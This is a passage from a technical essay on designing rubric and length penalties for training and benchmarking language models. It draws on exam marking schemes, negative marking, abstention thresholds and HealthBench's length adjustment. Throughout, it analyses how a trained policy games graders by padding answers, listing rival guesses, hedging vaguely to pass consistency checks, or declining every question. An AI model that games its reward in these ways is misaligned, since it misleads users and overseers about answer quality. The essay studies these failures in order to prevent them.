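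Suppose the policy instead adds a useful exception about heart valves, with a 30% chance of matching an item that the answer doesn't yet meet. The expected total is again 0.49. In both cases, the added sentence raises the expected total by 0.03, and the policy should leave it out if the checker is likely enough to flag it. If $q$ is the probability of a flag, the break-even points are as follows.

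| What happens after a flag | Condition for leaving the sentence out | Break-even $q$ |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct 0.05 | $0.05q > 0.03$ | 60% |
| Deduct 0.10 | $0.10q > 0.03$ | 30% |
| Cancel the credit of both claims | $0.09(1-q) < 0.06$ | 33% |
| Give the whole answer zero | $0.49(1-q) < 0.46$ | 6% |

For a rule to discourage contradictions and leave exceptions alone, the checker must flag contradictions more often than the rule's break-even rate and exceptions less often. If it catches 80% of contradictions and wrongly flags 20% of exceptions, cancelling the credit works, and so does either deduction. Scoring the whole answer zero stops the contradictions, but it also teaches the policy to drop the warning about heart valves. That rule is suitable only for a checker with very few false alarms, though it works even if the checker misses most contradictions.

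A deduction is the most adjustable of these rules because its size sets the break-even rate. A developer also has to decide whether to apply it once per answer or once per contradiction. One deduction per answer leaves every contradiction after the first unpenalized, while one per contradiction can penalize a single mistake several times, since one wrong sentence may conflict with five others.

Cancelling the credit earned by contradictory claims is the most targeted option because it leaves the rest of the answer's score unchanged. Some human examiners similarly withhold the mark when a wrong answer accompanies the right one. The checker has to identify which items each claim satisfied, which is more work than giving a yes-or-no verdict.

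The failure clauses in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offer a compromise between cancelling the points for two contradictory claims and cancelling all the answer's points. A clause could cancel the points for all items about managing the drug if the answer gives incompatible instructions. The answer would keep any points for clear language or for listing the signs of a clot.

Some judge prompts already contain parts of a consistency check. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the judge scores each item separately for coverage of the required information and for correctness. It also scores the whole answer for coherence and for the support behind its claims, including claims that the rubric doesn't mention. A contradiction can therefore lower a score even if no item forbids it. Shan and Shao mention related criteria in published training systems. The role-playing criteria for the language model GLM-5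 include consistency over a long dialogue, and the rubrics for the speech model Step-Audio-R1.5 include keeping to one persona. These criteria cover consistency between turns rather than between two claims in one medical answer.

Rewriting the items can prevent some contradictions from earning credit. *OpenTumorBoard* (2026), a benchmark based on meetings in which specialists plan the treatment of cancer patients, has the judge score surgery as one decision, whether the answer recommends operating or says surgery isn't appropriate. The surgery rubric could likewise replace "says to stop" and "says to continue" with one item on what the patient should do with the drug in the last five days. A judge would then have to consider both instructions in the same verdict and notice that they disagree. The benchmark's judge still scores surgery, drug and radiation treatment, next steps and clinical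 trials independently, so it could miss the contradiction in an answer that rules out an operation but plans chemotherapy after it.

### What passes a consistency check

An answer can be consistent and wrong throughout. In the ivermectin task described by Qin and colleagues, the answer of 0.0% that scored 100 contains no contradiction, so a perfect consistency check would have left its score unchanged. Comparing several answers doesn't solve this either. In one legal case in *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, two competing answers relied on the same nonexistent state statute.

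Vague wording also passes the checker. For example, "The drug may need adjusting around the time of surgery" is compatible with stopping the drug, continuing it or halving the dose. A policy under pressure to avoid contradictions can therefore pass by making fewer definite claims. Whether that lowers its reward depends on how strictly the judge applies the items. Suppose the probabilities are still 60% for stopping, 30% for continuing and 10% for halving the dose, the checker makes no mistakes, and the policy gives at most two flat instructions. The best approach to item 1 then changes as follows.

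| | Judge accepts any mention | Judge requires an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No consistency check | List all three options: 0.10 | Give two instructions: 0.09 |
| Consistency check | List all three options: 0.10 | Give one instruction: 0.06 |

If the judge gives credit for any mention, the consistency check changes nothing, because an answer can list what "some patients" do without contradicting itself. The check matters only when the judge also requires the answer to commit. The policy's best option is to give its best guess only when both requirements apply. In that case, a policy that is 60% sure has no reason to tell the patient so unless another item rewards it.

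## How examiners deal with lists, guesses and contradictions

A student who can't remember which of three dates is right may write down all three and hope the examiner ticks the correct one. Exam boards' marking instructions contain several rules against this kind of hedging. A judge scoring a language model's answers could apply some of these rules directly, but others rely on something open-ended questions lack, such as a fixed number of answers.

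### Surplus answers and contradicted answers

AQA's *GCSE Biology 8461/1H Paper 1 Higher Tier Mark scheme* (2022) contains the marking instructions for an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. Its principle for lists is "right + wrong = wrong". When a student gives more than the required number of answers, each wrong answer cancels a right one. If the question is to name two magnetic materials, "iron, steel, tin" earns one mark out of two. If the question is to give the pH of an acidic solution for one mark, "green, 5" earns nothing, because green indicates a neutral solution.

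With $N$ marks available, $R$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones, a simple formula fits these examples:

$$\text{marks} = \max(0,\ \min(R, N) - W)$$

Under this formula, a surplus answer can never raise the mark. Suppose a student has named two materials and might add a third. If the first two are both right, the student already has full marks. If only one is right, the student has one mark, and a correct third answer leaves it at one because the wrong answer now cancels one of the two right ones. Guessing within the first two places still carries no penalty, since the rule applies only when there are too many answers, so a student who knows only iron loses nothing by adding tin as a guess.

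Neutral additions also lose no marks. "Cobalt, nickel, nail" earns both marks because examiners treat "nail" as neutral. The list rule therefore deters students from adding rival guesses, but not from padding their answers.

For answers that aren't lists, AQA's mark schemes sort likely responses into those that examiners should allow, ignore or not accept. A response marked "do not accept" loses the mark even if the correct answer appears beside it. In one question about cells, where the answer is respiration, examiners allow "releases energy" but do not accept "produces energy", so a student who writes both doesn't get the mark. The failure clauses in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* work similarly, though each covers a group of items.

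Such a rule works only if the author of the mark scheme has foreseen the wrong answers. AQA's examiners therefore read real scripts before marking starts and agree how to mark any responses that the scheme doesn't cover. Language models usually write training rubrics before the policy has answered anything. A developer could copy AQA's procedure by sampling answers from the policy and adding the common errors to the rubric.

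In the United States, the College Board runs Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which school students take for university credit. Its 2024 psychology guidelines have a narrower rule, under which wrong information loses a student the point only if it directly contradicts the correct information that would have earned it. For example, proactive interference means that older memories disrupt newer ones, so a student who describes it as interference from both older and newer information loses the point. The guidelines also warn that a correct answer among several incorrect ones on the same concept may earn nothing, which comes close to AQA's list rule. The 2025 guidelines widened the contradiction rule from a single point to a whole part of a question.

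On some other AP exams, such as environmental science, if a question asks for two examples, the examiner scores the first two and ignores the rest. AQA examiners instead mark the answer as a whole, even when the paper provides numbered lines.

The rules differ widely in how they would treat this invented student answer to the question about two magnetic materials: "Iron, nickel, tin. Nickel is not magnetic."

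| Rule | Marks out of 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for any correct mention | 2 | Iron and nickel both appear |
| AQA's list rule | 0 | Tin and the last sentence are two errors |
| First two answers only | 2 | The examiner stops reading at nickel |
| AP contradiction rule | 1 | The last sentence cancels nickel, but tin contradicts nothing |
| Half a mark off for each false statement | 1 | Two errors cost one mark in total |

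Scoring only the first answers gives this student full marks, but the extra answers earn nothing. In training, the rule rewards a policy for putting its most likely guess first and gives it no reason to add or omit others. The rule also requires the question to specify a number of answers, so a judge could use it for rubric items that ask for a list, such as three symptoms, but not for an open request for advice.

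### Marking without counting points

AQA marks its six-mark questions by level instead of counting points. The mark scheme for one question, on the merits of meat and meat-free burgers, suggests 24 points that an answer might include, from fibre to methane. Relevant points without logical links earn one or two marks, however many the student makes. An answer needs a judgement supported by strongly linked reasons to earn five or six marks, but it doesn't need to cover all 24 points.

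Exhaustive coverage therefore earns at most a third of the marks unless the student also connects the points and reaches a conclusion. This marking method resembles the single overall score that worked better than a sum when Liu and colleagues trained medical models. However, it doesn't reward brevity, because examiners ignore irrelevant points. An incorrect statement that contradicts a correct one only rules out full marks, so it may lose a strong answer one mark and a weak answer none.

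### What a wrong statement should cost

Negative marking takes marks away for wrong content instead of giving zero. Suppose a right statement gains 1 mark and a wrong one loses $L$. A statement with probability $p$ of being right changes the expected score by $p - (1-p)L$, so adding it pays only when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A second answer with a 30% chance of being right lowers the expected score once $L$ exceeds $0.3/0.7$, or about 0.43. The next table applies this calculation to the three rival candidates from earlier, which have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Each column shows how much one candidate adds to the expected score if the examiner marks every candidate separately.

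| Loss per wrong answer | First candidate (50%) | Second candidate (30%) | Third candidate (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.50 | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| 0.25 | +0.375 | +0.125 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.40 | −0.60 |

If the loss is between 0.43 and 1, the best response is to give only the first candidate. Above 1, it is best to give none. The suitable range differs from question to question. If the best guess had a 40% chance of being right, it would be best to leave it out at any loss above 0.67. A single value of $L$ therefore sets the same standard of confidence for every statement, which may be too strict for a remark about diet and too lax for a drug dose.

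Negative marking can also increase the advantage of hedging. Suppose the judge gives one verdict on the whole answer and accepts any mention of the right candidate. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a best guess with a 50% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, while naming all three candidates is certain to score 1. Without the penalty, the scores are 0.5 and 1, so the penalty doubles the advantage of hedging. Penalizing wrong answers can discourage lists only if the developer deducts points for each wrong candidate or makes the judge reject lists.

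Multiple-choice exams long used a particular value of $L$. If each question has $k$ options, the classical correction for guessing is

$$\text{score} = R - \frac{W}{k-1}$$

Here $L = 1/(k-1)$, so the break-even probability is $1/k$, the chance that a blind guess is right. With five options, a wrong answer loses a quarter of a mark, and a student who guesses blindly gains nothing on average. Partial knowledge still helps. A student who can rule out one option and guesses among the other four gains an average of 0.25 − 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.06 of a mark.

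The formula gives little guidance for free text. An open question has so many possible answers that $k$ is very large and the penalty is close to zero. That is reasonable if the only aim is to cancel blind luck, since a blind guess at an open question hardly ever succeeds. But a policy's second-best guess isn't blind, and the penalty that deters it has to reflect the harm a wrong statement does to the reader.

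The NCLEX, the licensing exam for nurses in the United States, applies a larger penalty on questions that tell candidates to select every option that applies. Each correct selection gains a point and each incorrect one loses a point, so the break-even probability is 50%. If three of five options are correct, a candidate who selects all five gets 3 − 2 = 1 point out of 3.

However, a question's score can't fall below zero, which weakens the penalty for the candidates who know least. Without this limit, a candidate who selects one option with a 40% chance of being right would lose 0.2 points on average. With the limit, the candidate gains 0.4 on average, because a wrong selection loses no points. HealthBench also clips scores at zero, so it has the same weakness.

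### How candidates respond to penalties

The classical correction can change the ranking of candidates only when some of them leave questions blank. If every candidate answers all $n$ questions, then $W = n - R$, and the corrected score becomes $(kR - n)/(k-1)$, a straight-line rescaling of the number right. The order of candidates therefore stays the same, and so does the test's reliability, meaning how consistently it ranks them.

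A candidate who dislikes risk may skip a question despite having a 40% chance of getting it right, well above the 20% break-even point on a five-option test. A candidate with the same knowledge who answers it will score higher on average. The penalty for wrong answers therefore removes some of the luck from scores but makes them depend partly on willingness to guess, so it doesn't necessarily make them more reliable.

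Willingness to guess can differ between groups. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap in test scores*, studied what happened when Chile stopped penalizing wrong answers on its national university entrance exam. Women had skipped more questions than men, and that gap shrank by 70% after the change. The gap in scores also narrowed, mainly among the strongest candidates.

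The SAT, the main US university admissions test, deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer until 2016. The College Board dropped the deduction partly to simplify scoring and partly to encourage students to give their best answer to every question. It had already dropped the penalty from AP exams, where the multiple-choice score for most courses is now just the number of correct answers, according to College Board's *How are AP Exams scored?*. The change removed an unfair disadvantage for cautious students, but it also gave a blind guess a higher expected score than a blank answer.

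Risk aversion matters less in training with GRPO, where updates favour whatever earns more reward on average. It is harder to ensure that the policy can distinguish answers that are likely to be right from those that aren't. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) makes this point about a similar rule, which gives models an incentive to answer selectively but doesn't ensure that they can estimate their chance of being right.

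### Thoroughness in clinical checklists

Medical schools have used checklists resembling rubrics since at least the 1970s, in the objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Candidates move between short stations, often five to ten minutes long. At each one they examine or interview a patient, usually an actor, while an examiner ticks off what they do. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* warns that a candidate can compensate for missing something essential by collecting many other marks, and still pass the station.

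Patient management problems, a written format popular in the 1970s, had a similar weakness. Candidates worked through a case by choosing questions, examinations and tests from a long list, and each choice carried a weight. Doctors tended to choose more items than they would with a real patient, and the scoring favoured those who gathered the most information. Some choices carried negative weights, but these were mostly harmful or clearly needless steps.

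*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) tested whether checklist scores rise with experience. Fourteen medical students on clinical placements, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 practising family doctors each conducted two 15-minute interviews with actors playing psychiatric patients. For each interview, an examiner completed a yes-or-no checklist and gave overall ratings. The practising doctors did best on the overall ratings and worst on the checklists.

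Experienced doctors probably ask fewer routine questions because they pursue the possibilities that matter, whereas students ask everything they have learned to ask. The experiment doesn't prove that the practising doctors interviewed better. Their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than those of the other two groups, and examiners could probably tell who was experienced, which may have raised the overall ratings. But the students' extra questions didn't give them a clear advantage in diagnosis either, so they earned checklist points for thoroughness that had no visible benefit to the patient.

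Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues followed this up in *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (2002), analysing videotapes of 42 people at the same three levels, who each conducted two 15-minute interviews. They argued that better scoring requires understanding how experts' interviewing style differs from novices'. A developer who wants a rubric to reward expertise would similarly have to study what experts leave out, because a list of facts from a reference answer doesn't contain that information.

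In *The risks of thoroughness*, Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996) tested whether overall ratings are too subjective to be reliable, using 96 medical students in an eight-station OSCE. Examiners used detailed checklists for 39 of the students and gave the other 57 a single overall rating per station. Examiners giving overall ratings did not fill in a checklist first, so it couldn't shape their impressions. The two methods were equally consistent between examiners and between stations, and correlated about equally well with a multiple-choice test. Cunnington and colleagues concluded that overall ratings were as reliable as checklists and might be more valid.

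Checklists sometimes do register expertise. In later exams for internal medicine trainees in their first to fourth years, checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training on 13 of 27 stations. Ratings rose while checklist scores did not on only one station. These results may differ from the 1999 result because trainees have had less time than practising doctors to abandon the exhaustive routine. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* supports using both methods. It also cites growing evidence that ratings of broad areas of competence are more reliable than checklists and better at separating levels of ability, and recommends limiting checklists to items that distinguish good candidates from poor ones.

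### Stating the penalty in tests of language models

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed bringing negative marking to the benchmarks that developers use to compare models. They argue that models keep stating plausible falsehoods partly because most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

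OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older model is ahead on accuracy alone. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, their scores per 100 questions are $24 - 75L$ and $22 - 26L$, so a penalty of just over 0.04 points reverses the ranking.

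Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, within each question, to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$, which is the break-even formula solved for $L$. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a loss of 1, and a threshold of 90% to a loss of 9. For 75%, the paper gives a loss of 2, but its formula gives 3. With a loss of 2, guessing would be worthwhile when confidence is above about 67%.

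Similar penalties exist in Indian entrance exams such as the JEE and NEET and in the American Mathematics Competitions. Kalai and colleagues emphasise that candidates in these exams know the rule in advance, and they would tell language models the rule too, partly because a hidden threshold forces a choice between models that answer more and models that make fewer mistakes. With a stated threshold, one model could be best at every setting. They also want established benchmarks to adopt the rule, since developers can ignore a separate test for false statements.

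The proposal fits short factual questions better than the long answers that rubrics grade. For a request such as a biography, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a response with one or more falsehoods as an error, though they acknowledge that degrees of error would be more natural. If each statement independently has a 99% chance of being right, an answer with 28 statements has a 75% chance of containing no errors, and one with 29 falls just below that. At a threshold of 75%, the rule would therefore limit the length of an answer even though each statement is very reliable. As with all-or-nothing rubric items, mistakes after the first would not lower the score further.

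Several replies tested whether models follow a stated penalty, and most found that they do so poorly. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, and offered "I don't know" as an answer. In one version, a wrong answer lost 100 points, so a model should have answered only if it was more than 99% sure. The models still rarely declined. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) varied the penalty and also had models state their confidence. The share of questions they declined hardly changed, although scores improved when a separate program discarded the answers with low stated confidence.

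Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, examined why a model might decline more often without following the threshold. The main experiment tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It used a later wording of the rule, in which a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns $t$ and a mistake earns 0. These are the original scores multiplied by $1-t$, with $t$ then added, so the break-even point is the same.

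| Wording of the prompt | Declined at a threshold of 50% | Declined at 75% | Declined at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule only | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Scoring rule, plus a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The models declined slightly fewer questions as the threshold rose, whereas a model that followed the rule would have declined more. Changes in wording had much larger effects. The added line about the form of the reply raised the share of questions declined from 20% to 91%, and at a threshold of 75%, two paraphrases of the same rule led the models to decline 35% and 10% of questions. A developer who saw the jump to 91% might attribute it to the penalty rather than the reply format.

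Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain the result. In another test, Moon showed the models their own answer and its probability of being right, and their decisions about whether to answer still barely depended on the threshold. The exceptions were two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, which did respond to a stated probability. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed how often they declined by only about 3 percentage points.

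Leading models seem to do somewhat better. According to Moon, a later version of the paper by Kalai and colleagues reports that four of them declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored lower than they would have by declining every question.

Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, by estimating each answer's chance of being right and withholding answers that fell below the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this clearly beat the prompt with the added line. The method needed labelled examples to turn the model's self-assessment into usable probabilities, and the adjustment didn't always transfer to other questions. At a threshold of 75%, estimates adjusted on one set of trivia questions did worse on a second set than declining every question.

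Training a model to follow stated thresholds was also unreliable. After Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model with thresholds of 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, although it should have answered more at the lower threshold. At 75%, it answered 1%, but asking it to reply in a few words raised that to at least 93%.

These failures occur in models that have to read a rule and act on it. Negative marking in a training reward doesn't require the model to do this, because the updates make penalized statements less likely whether or not the prompt mentions a penalty. Moon's review of earlier work supports the distinction. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, a single model that was given the penalty in its prompt responded weakly to it, while models that were each trained under one fixed penalty did better than an external threshold when the penalty was high.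 But Moon also cites a case in which a model that could earn reward by declining learned to decline every question.

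## Charging for length

Negative marking depends on a judge that can find each wrong statement. A length penalty needs only a character count, which takes almost no effort to compute and doesn't vary from judge to judge. If two answers meet the same items, the longer one probably contains more that the reader doesn't need, so evaluators have long used length as a rough substitute for precision.

### An allowance for each fact

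An early version comes from TREC, in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluates search and question-answering systems. From 2003, its question-answering track included questions about who a person was or what a term meant. Assessors listed the facts a good answer might contain and marked each as vital or merely acceptable. Recall was the share of vital facts the answer included. Precision was harder to measure because assessors could not reliably count the separate facts in a passage, so the organisers used the answer's length instead.

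Each matched fact, vital or acceptable, earned the answer an allowance of 100 characters, not counting spaces. With $L$ for the length of the answer and $A$ for its total allowance,

$$P = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } L \le A \\ 1 - \dfrac{L - A}{L} & \text{if } L > A \end{cases}$$

Beyond the allowance, the precision $P$ simplifies to $A/L$, so an answer twice as long as its allowance has a precision of 0.5. The final score combined precision with recall $R$:

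$$F = \frac{(\beta^2 + 1)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives recall more influence. The organisers set it to 5 in 2003 and lowered it to 3 the next year.

These settings penalized extra text only lightly. Suppose an answer gives three of five vital facts and one acceptable fact in 400 characters. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.6, so with $\beta = 5$ it scores 0.61. If writing more adds a fourth vital fact, the answer can grow to about 5,700 characters before it scores lower than the original. With $\beta = 3$, the limit is about 2,400.

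One advantage of the allowance over most later rules is that it grows with the number of matched facts. An answer with ten matched facts can be five times as long as one with two. But a true and useful fact that isn't on the assessors' list doesn't increase the allowance.

### A price per character

OpenAI introduced a simpler charge for HealthBench in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the reason: a developer could use length to raise scores without making the answers more useful or safer. To set the price, OpenAI ran several of its models at different verbosity settings and estimated how much the score rose with length. The adjusted score is

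$$\text{adjusted} = \text{score} - k \cdot \frac{L - 2000}{500}$$

where scores run from 0 to 100 and $L$ is the length of the answer in characters. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains them. The rate $k$ differs between versions of the benchmark.

| Version | Points per 500 characters |
|---|---|
| HealthBench | 2.99 |
| HealthBench Hard, a more difficult subset | 3.92 |
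| HealthBench Professional, with clinicians' requests | 1.47 |
| HealthBench Consensus, with only criteria that physicians had agreed on | 0.20 |

The rate for HealthBench Consensus is probably so low because OpenAI's models already score about 95 on it, and longer answers can't raise that score much.

Two older models show how the adjustment works. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 50.8 on HealthBench with answers averaging 2,208 characters, 208 over the reference length, so it loses 208/500 × 2.99, or 1.2 points, and ends at 49.6. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 47.9 with answers averaging 1,724 characters, 276 under the reference length, so it gains 1.7 points and also ends at 49.6. GPT-5.1 Instant's original lead of 2.9 points is almost exactly what the adjustment predicts from its longer answers.

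The adjustment can also change which model ranks first. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these HealthBench results, which reflect the company's September 22 correction to the health scores.

| Model | Score before adjustment | Average length in characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 58.7 | 2,285 | 57.0 |
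| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.4 | 1,930 | 55.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 |

GPT-6 Astra ranks third of the five before the adjustment and first after it. On HealthBench Professional, it leads with or without the adjustment. Its answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the adjustment lowers its score from 68.2 to 64.7, while GPT-5.6 Sol's falls from 64.1 to 60.5. OpenAI recommends the Professional version for comparing leading models because it believes the original HealthBench is close to the point where differences between them are mostly noise.

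Shorter answers can account for much of a reported improvement. In August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with updated versions of its GPT-5.6 models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the new GPT-5.6 Sol improved on its predecessor's length-adjusted HealthBench score by 3.6 points, from 51.4 to 55.0. Before the adjustment, the improvement was 1.2 points, from 50.9 to 52.1. The other 2.4 points came from answers that were 408 characters shorter. To judge whether the model's medical content improved, readers should therefore look at both scores and the length, all of which OpenAI publishes.

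### What the price measures

Better models may also write more. A length adjustment based on the correlation between length and score across different models would then penalize them for being better. A slope estimated by running the same model at several verbosity settings avoids that problem but leaves another, because a model that writes more also writes different things.

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) state this limit clearly in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*. Their Chinese-language benchmark includes 852 short clinical scenarios and 365 built from real laboratory reports, with rubrics by physicians. To estimate the effect of length, they asked two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, to interpret a third of the cases in each set concisely, normally or in detail. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 characters with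 the concise prompt to 1,900 with the detailed one, and Qwen3.8-Max's grew from about 820 to 2,500.

Scores rose with length for both models on both sets, by an average of 0.058 per 1,000 characters across the four combinations, on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's rate for HealthBench is 0.060 in the same units, but the similarity is probably a coincidence, since Chinese text carries more meaning per character.

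Zhao and colleagues point out that the slope combines the instruction's effects on length and content. A model asked for a detailed interpretation may add a calculation that the physicians wanted. Subtracting the whole slope then penalizes the model for useful work as well as padding.

The slope also differed between models. On the short scenarios, it was 0.079 per 1,000 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.042 for Qwen3.8-Max. A single penalty based on the average slope is therefore too small for the first model and too large for the second. Zhao and colleagues applied the average to ten models and call the result a sensitivity analysis because it doesn't remove the influence of length.

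The adjustment had little effect in their data. It left the ranking on the laboratory cases unchanged and changed the rank of a few models on the short scenarios. For example, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 0.453 to 0.407 and lost second place to Kimi-K3, which rose from 0.442 to 0.456.

The HealthBench length adjustment works better on a policy that learned to pad its answers. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy gained 9.6 points on HealthBench, but its answers also grew by about 1,400 characters, and adjusting for that growth at OpenAI's rate reduces the gain to 1.4 points. Judges without the rubric rated the longer answers slightly worse overall, which is much closer to the adjusted result than to the original one. The comparison is rough because OpenAI estimated the rate on its own models and with its own version of the benchmark.

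A linear length penalty gives absurd results for much longer answers. The policy that Liu and colleagues trained on a plain sum, with answers of about 11,700 characters, would lose 58 points and end at −26, while their ProRubric policy would end at −12. If the benchmark clipped negative scores to zero, the two policies would score the same. The average lengths that OpenAI reports for its models range from about 1,450 to 3,800 characters, so they don't support using the same rate for answers three times as long as the longest of these.

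### Charging during training

In a training reward, the length penalty for a sentence is the $c$ in the earlier condition for when adding one raises the reward. At the HealthBench rate, the penalty for a 100-character sentence is 0.6 points.

In the surgery example, each of the ten items is worth 10 points, so adding a sentence raises the expected score if it has more than a 6% chance of meeting an item. The added sentences each had a 30% chance, for an expected gain of 3 points before the length penalty, so the policy would still include them all unless the penalty were five times as high. In a rubric with 30 equal items, each is worth 3.3 points and the break-even chance rises to 18%, which would exclude more guesses but not these sentences.

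This weakness follows from how OpenAI set the rate. The rate equals the average gain from ordinary elaboration, so ordinary elaboration neither raises nor lowers the score, but better-targeted additions still raise it. That is reasonable for comparing models that were not trained against the rubric, but reinforcement learning favours additions that match more items than average.

Developers more often use a limit. Under a hard cap, generation stops at a fixed number of tokens, and an answer that runs over loses its ending, perhaps including the recommendation. A soft overlength penalty avoids this sudden loss by rising gradually between two lengths $a$ and $b$, up to a maximum $m$:

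$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } L \le a \\ m \cdot \dfrac{L - a}{b - a} & \text{if } a < L < b \\ m & \text{if } L \ge b \end{cases}$$

Liu and colleagues used a penalty of this kind, with $a$ at 4,096 tokens, $b$ at 8,192 and $m$ at 0.5, and it failed to stop answers from getting longer. If a token averages four characters and the reward runs from 0 to 1, adding a 100-character sentence lowers the reward by the following number of points out of 100.

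| Rule | At 1,500 characters | At 5,000 | At 12,000 | At 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench rate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hard cap at 2,000 tokens | 0 | 0 | Over the cap | Over the cap |
| Soft penalty from 4,096 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The soft penalty starts at about 16,400 characters, and Liu and colleagues' policy averaged 11,700, so most of its answers probably never incurred it. A threshold that high protects against runaway generation rather than padding. Lowering it makes the penalty work more like the HealthBench charge, but then the developer has to decide how long an answer should be. A threshold of 500 tokens might suit the surgery question but be far too low for a literature review.

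Under GRPO, even a tiny length penalty can have a large effect, because the algorithm rescales the rewards within each group. Suppose eight answers to a prompt meet exactly the same items, and four have 1,900 characters and four have 2,100. At the HealthBench rate, their scores differ by only 1.2 points, but the short answers still get an advantage of +1 and the long ones −1. Whenever the items don't separate the answers, length alone decides the update. This is desirable if all eight answers are good, but if they all miss the important decision, the update favors shorter answers without correcting the error.

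A linear charge for length can also rank a worse answer above a better one. On a hard prompt, one answer might score 40 with 800 characters and another 45 with 2,000. After the adjustment, the first has 47.2 and the second still has 45, so the update favours the answer that met fewer items.

*Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a reward designed to avoid this. The Chinese company Baichuan used it, along with rubrics and a modified form of GRPO, to train a medical model of the same name with 32 billion parameters. An answer can earn a bonus for brevity only if the rubric scores in its group are high and the answer itself is among the best, so the policy has to learn to answer well before it gains anything from being brief. On the hard prompt above, neither answer would get the bonus, so the one with 45 points would win. On an easier prompt, where the scores might be 90 and 92, both could qualify,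 and the bonus could put the shorter one ahead.

How well this condition works depends on the rubric. If a padded answer scores 95 by collecting easy items and a focused one scores 75, the focused one may not rank among the best, in which case it gets no bonus. The rule can remove text that earns no points, but it leaves in text that earns points for things the reader doesn't need. Baichuan-M2 scored above 32 on HealthBench Hard, which at the time only GPT-5 had done. That score reflects the whole training recipe, including a simulated patient and several stages of reinforcement learning, so it isn't evidence for the brevity bonus in particular.

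### The same price for padding and substance

A penalty on character count is the same for useful and useless text of equal length. In the surgery example, the policy might add "If you have a mechanical heart valve, ring your cardiologist before stopping" or "It is natural to feel anxious before surgery, and many patients have questions." Each sentence has just under 80 characters and lowers the score by a little under half a point, but only the first could prevent a stroke. If the rubric's author didn't think of heart valves, a policy that drops whichever sentence is less likely to earn a tick might drop the warning.

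The charge has even less effect on rival answers, because they are short. In the earlier example, adding "Keep taking the drug until the operation" to an answer that told the patient to stop raised the expected reward by 3 points, while the charge for those 40 characters was a quarter of a point. Wu and colleagues saw the same weakness in training, when their search agent responded to a length penalty by listing its guesses more compactly. Liu and colleagues cut the length of their policy's answers by 42% and found that shorter answers are not necessarily more suitable.

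Fixing the reference length at 2,000 characters creates a further difficulty, since questions need different amounts of text. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measure length against what each question requires. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough: 60 that are empty or too vague to answer, 126 simple factual questions, and 118 requests for one line of code. For each, they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest that is still correct and clear. With $B$ for its length, the excess is

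$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\ L - B)$$

The YapBench paper argues that without a baseline, a length measure mixes necessary content with unnecessary text. One of its prompts is a request for the capital of Australia. A 1,500-character answer would earn a credit of 3 points under the HealthBench formula, whereas YapBench would count nearly all of it as excess. Across 76 models, the typical excess varied about tenfold.

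YapBench also gives no credit for answers shorter than the baseline, so a model can't raise its score by leaving out something necessary. But it measures length separately from correctness, and an empty answer has no excess length, so a developer would have to combine YapBench with a test of correctness.

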